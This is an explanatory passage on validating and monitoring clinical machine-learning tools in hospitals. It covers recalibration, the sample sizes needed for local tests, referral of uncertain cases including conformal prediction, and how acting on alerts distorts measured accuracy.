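A hospital can recalibrate a model by replacing the log-odds of each predicted risk *p*, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], with *a* + *b* × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. Changing *a* moves all the risks up or down, and changing *b* spreads them out or draws them together. The hospital needs local data to estimate only these two numbers, not the thousands or millions of weights in a network. After recalibration, a predicted risk of 10% again corresponds to an actual risk of about 10%, so the hospital can keep a threshold that reflects the harm of a missed case.

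As noted earlier, neither method can correct the order in which the tool ranks patients.

### The case for repeated local tests

Developers usually rely on external validation, a test on data from an institution that supplied no training data. Youssef and colleagues argue that hospitals should instead test each tool on their own patients before using it and regularly afterward. Researchers often choose the data for an external validation because they are available, not because they resemble data from the hospitals that will buy the tool. A single test also cannot show how performance will change over time. Companies that run machine learning outside medicine already monitor and update their models routinely.

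In *All models are local*, Youssef and colleagues argue against relying on tests from a similar hospital, because no validated measure of similarity exists and two hospitals with similar patients can still differ in equipment and working habits. These are good reasons for caution, but the argument goes too far if results from many hospitals already show that a tool is useful nearly everywhere, as they do for ADNEX.

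A more serious objection is that small hospitals cannot afford the tests. If 7% of admitted patients have the disease, a hospital needs about 1,430 admissions to include 100 cases. If the tool finds 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is

*0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.80 ± 0.08*

so the true figure could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Halving this uncertainty takes nearly four times as many cases.

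| Precision of the sensitivity estimate | Cases needed | Time with 5,000 admissions a year | Time with 40,000 admissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±8 points | 100 | 3½ months | 2 weeks |
| ±4 points | 384 | 13 months | 7 weeks |

Detecting a change is harder still, because both the old and new results are uncertain. With 100 cases in each test, sensitivity would have to fall from 80% to about 62% for the hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. A small hospital that repeats the test every few months would therefore miss most moderate declines. It would also have to pay staff to review records and confirm who had the disease.

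Small hospitals can shorten the wait by using past records, but they still have to review them. They could also pool their results if they use the same version of the tool and similar equipment, but a pooled average can hide a fault at one hospital. Some useful checks need far fewer cases. The same 1,430 admissions include 1,330 patients without the disease, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within about 1.6 points. Even a small hospital can therefore find out quickly whether a tool will produce too many false alerts. Small hospitals need help with measuring sensitivity, but that is no reason to skip local tests altogether.

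### Referring uncertain cases

A tool can leave some cases to a doctor. Under the simplest rule, it makes no recommendation for patients whose predicted risk lies between two thresholds, such as 20% and 80%. For example, a tool might be right on 900 of 1,000 scans, including 679 of the 700 it is most confident about and 221 of the other 300. If doctors read those 300 instead and are right on 255, the total rises to 934. Accuracy improves only if doctors do better than the tool on its uncertain cases, which may also be the ones doctors find hardest. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a similar rule, based on risk rather than uncertainty, to decide which examinations a second radiologist should read.

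Confidence-based referral fails when a tool is confidently wrong, as when the classifier in BIFOLD's example mistook a malignant patch for healthy tissue. Disagreement between several trained versions can be a better warning. In the toy classifier, the texture and colour versions agree on every image from the training hospitals but disagree on about half of those from the new one. A hospital could send these images to a doctor instead of averaging the predictions. However, this would not catch errors caused by a shortcut that every version had learned.

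Conformal prediction is a method that chooses which cases to refer and guarantees an error rate under certain conditions. The hospital or developer

1. collects *n* patients with known diagnoses who played no part in training;
2. calculates for each patient 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so that a higher number means a worse prediction;
3. sorts these numbers and picks the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the accepted error rate;
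4. gives each new patient every diagnosis for which 1 minus the predicted probability is no higher than the chosen number.

With 99 patients and an error rate of 10%, the chosen number is the 90th smallest. If that number is 0.7, the method keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with an 85% probability of disease gets only "disease". A patient with a 60% probability gets both "disease" and "no disease", and a doctor decides.

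The guarantee assumes that the patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new patient is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The new patient's number is therefore among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the answers include the correct diagnosis. The guarantee requires no other assumption about the model.

A distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the version of the toy classifier that relies on colour always gives its top diagnosis a probability of 95%. At the training hospitals, the method would normally give every patient a single answer, and about 95% of these answers would be correct. At the new hospital, it would still give every patient a single answer and refer nobody, but only half of the answers would be correct.

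Recalculating the chosen number with data from patients at the new hospital restores the guarantee, but this again requires local cases. The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients. If 7% of patients have the disease, a tool that always outputs "no disease" is right 93% of the time and meets a 90% target while missing every case. A hospital can prevent this by choosing separate numbers for patients with and without the disease, but this requires data from more local patients who have the disease.

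### Monitoring, and how alerts distort it

After installation, a hospital can monitor a tool's input data, its predictions and the patients' outcomes. The input data and predictions are available immediately. If a software upgrade tripled a program's recall rate from 10% to 30%, much as happened in Scotland, the number of women recalled in 200 examinations would rise from about 20 to 60, far more than chance could explain. One of the Scottish machines performed 200 examinations in about three weeks.

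A large fall in a tool's sensitivity can have little effect on the number of alerts. Suppose 7% of patients have the disease and the tool wrongly flags 10% of the others. If its sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, alerts would fall only from 149 to 135 per 1,000 patients. The hospital therefore has to check patients' outcomes as well, which can take months or years to become known. European rules will require makers to monitor high-risk tools after sale, but a maker that combines data from all its customers can miss a fault at one hospital.

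Outcomes become a misleading measure of a tool's accuracy when staff act on its alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The tool flags 80 of those 100 and 120 other patients. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
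| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The tool is no less accurate than before and has helped 40 patients, but its measured performance has fallen. If the treatment always worked, the tool's measured sensitivity would be zero. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new version could classify patients like those the alerts had helped as low risk and stop flagging them.

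Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have a condition and the tool flags 80 of them. If staff test everyone the tool flags but only half of the other patients, they find all 80 flagged cases but only 10 of the 20 that the tool missed. The recorded sensitivity is then 80 of 90, or 89%, while the true sensitivity is 80%.

A silent trial before installation gives a baseline without these distortions, but it goes out of date. To keep measuring accuracy, a hospital could withhold alerts for a random 10% of patients and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. This would also show whether the alerts help. Withholding alerts is easier to justify while their benefit is uncertain than after a trial has shown that they save lives. A small hospital would learn little from the comparison, because with 5,000 admissions a year, 7% of them with the disease, the group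 without alerts would include only about 35 cases a year.
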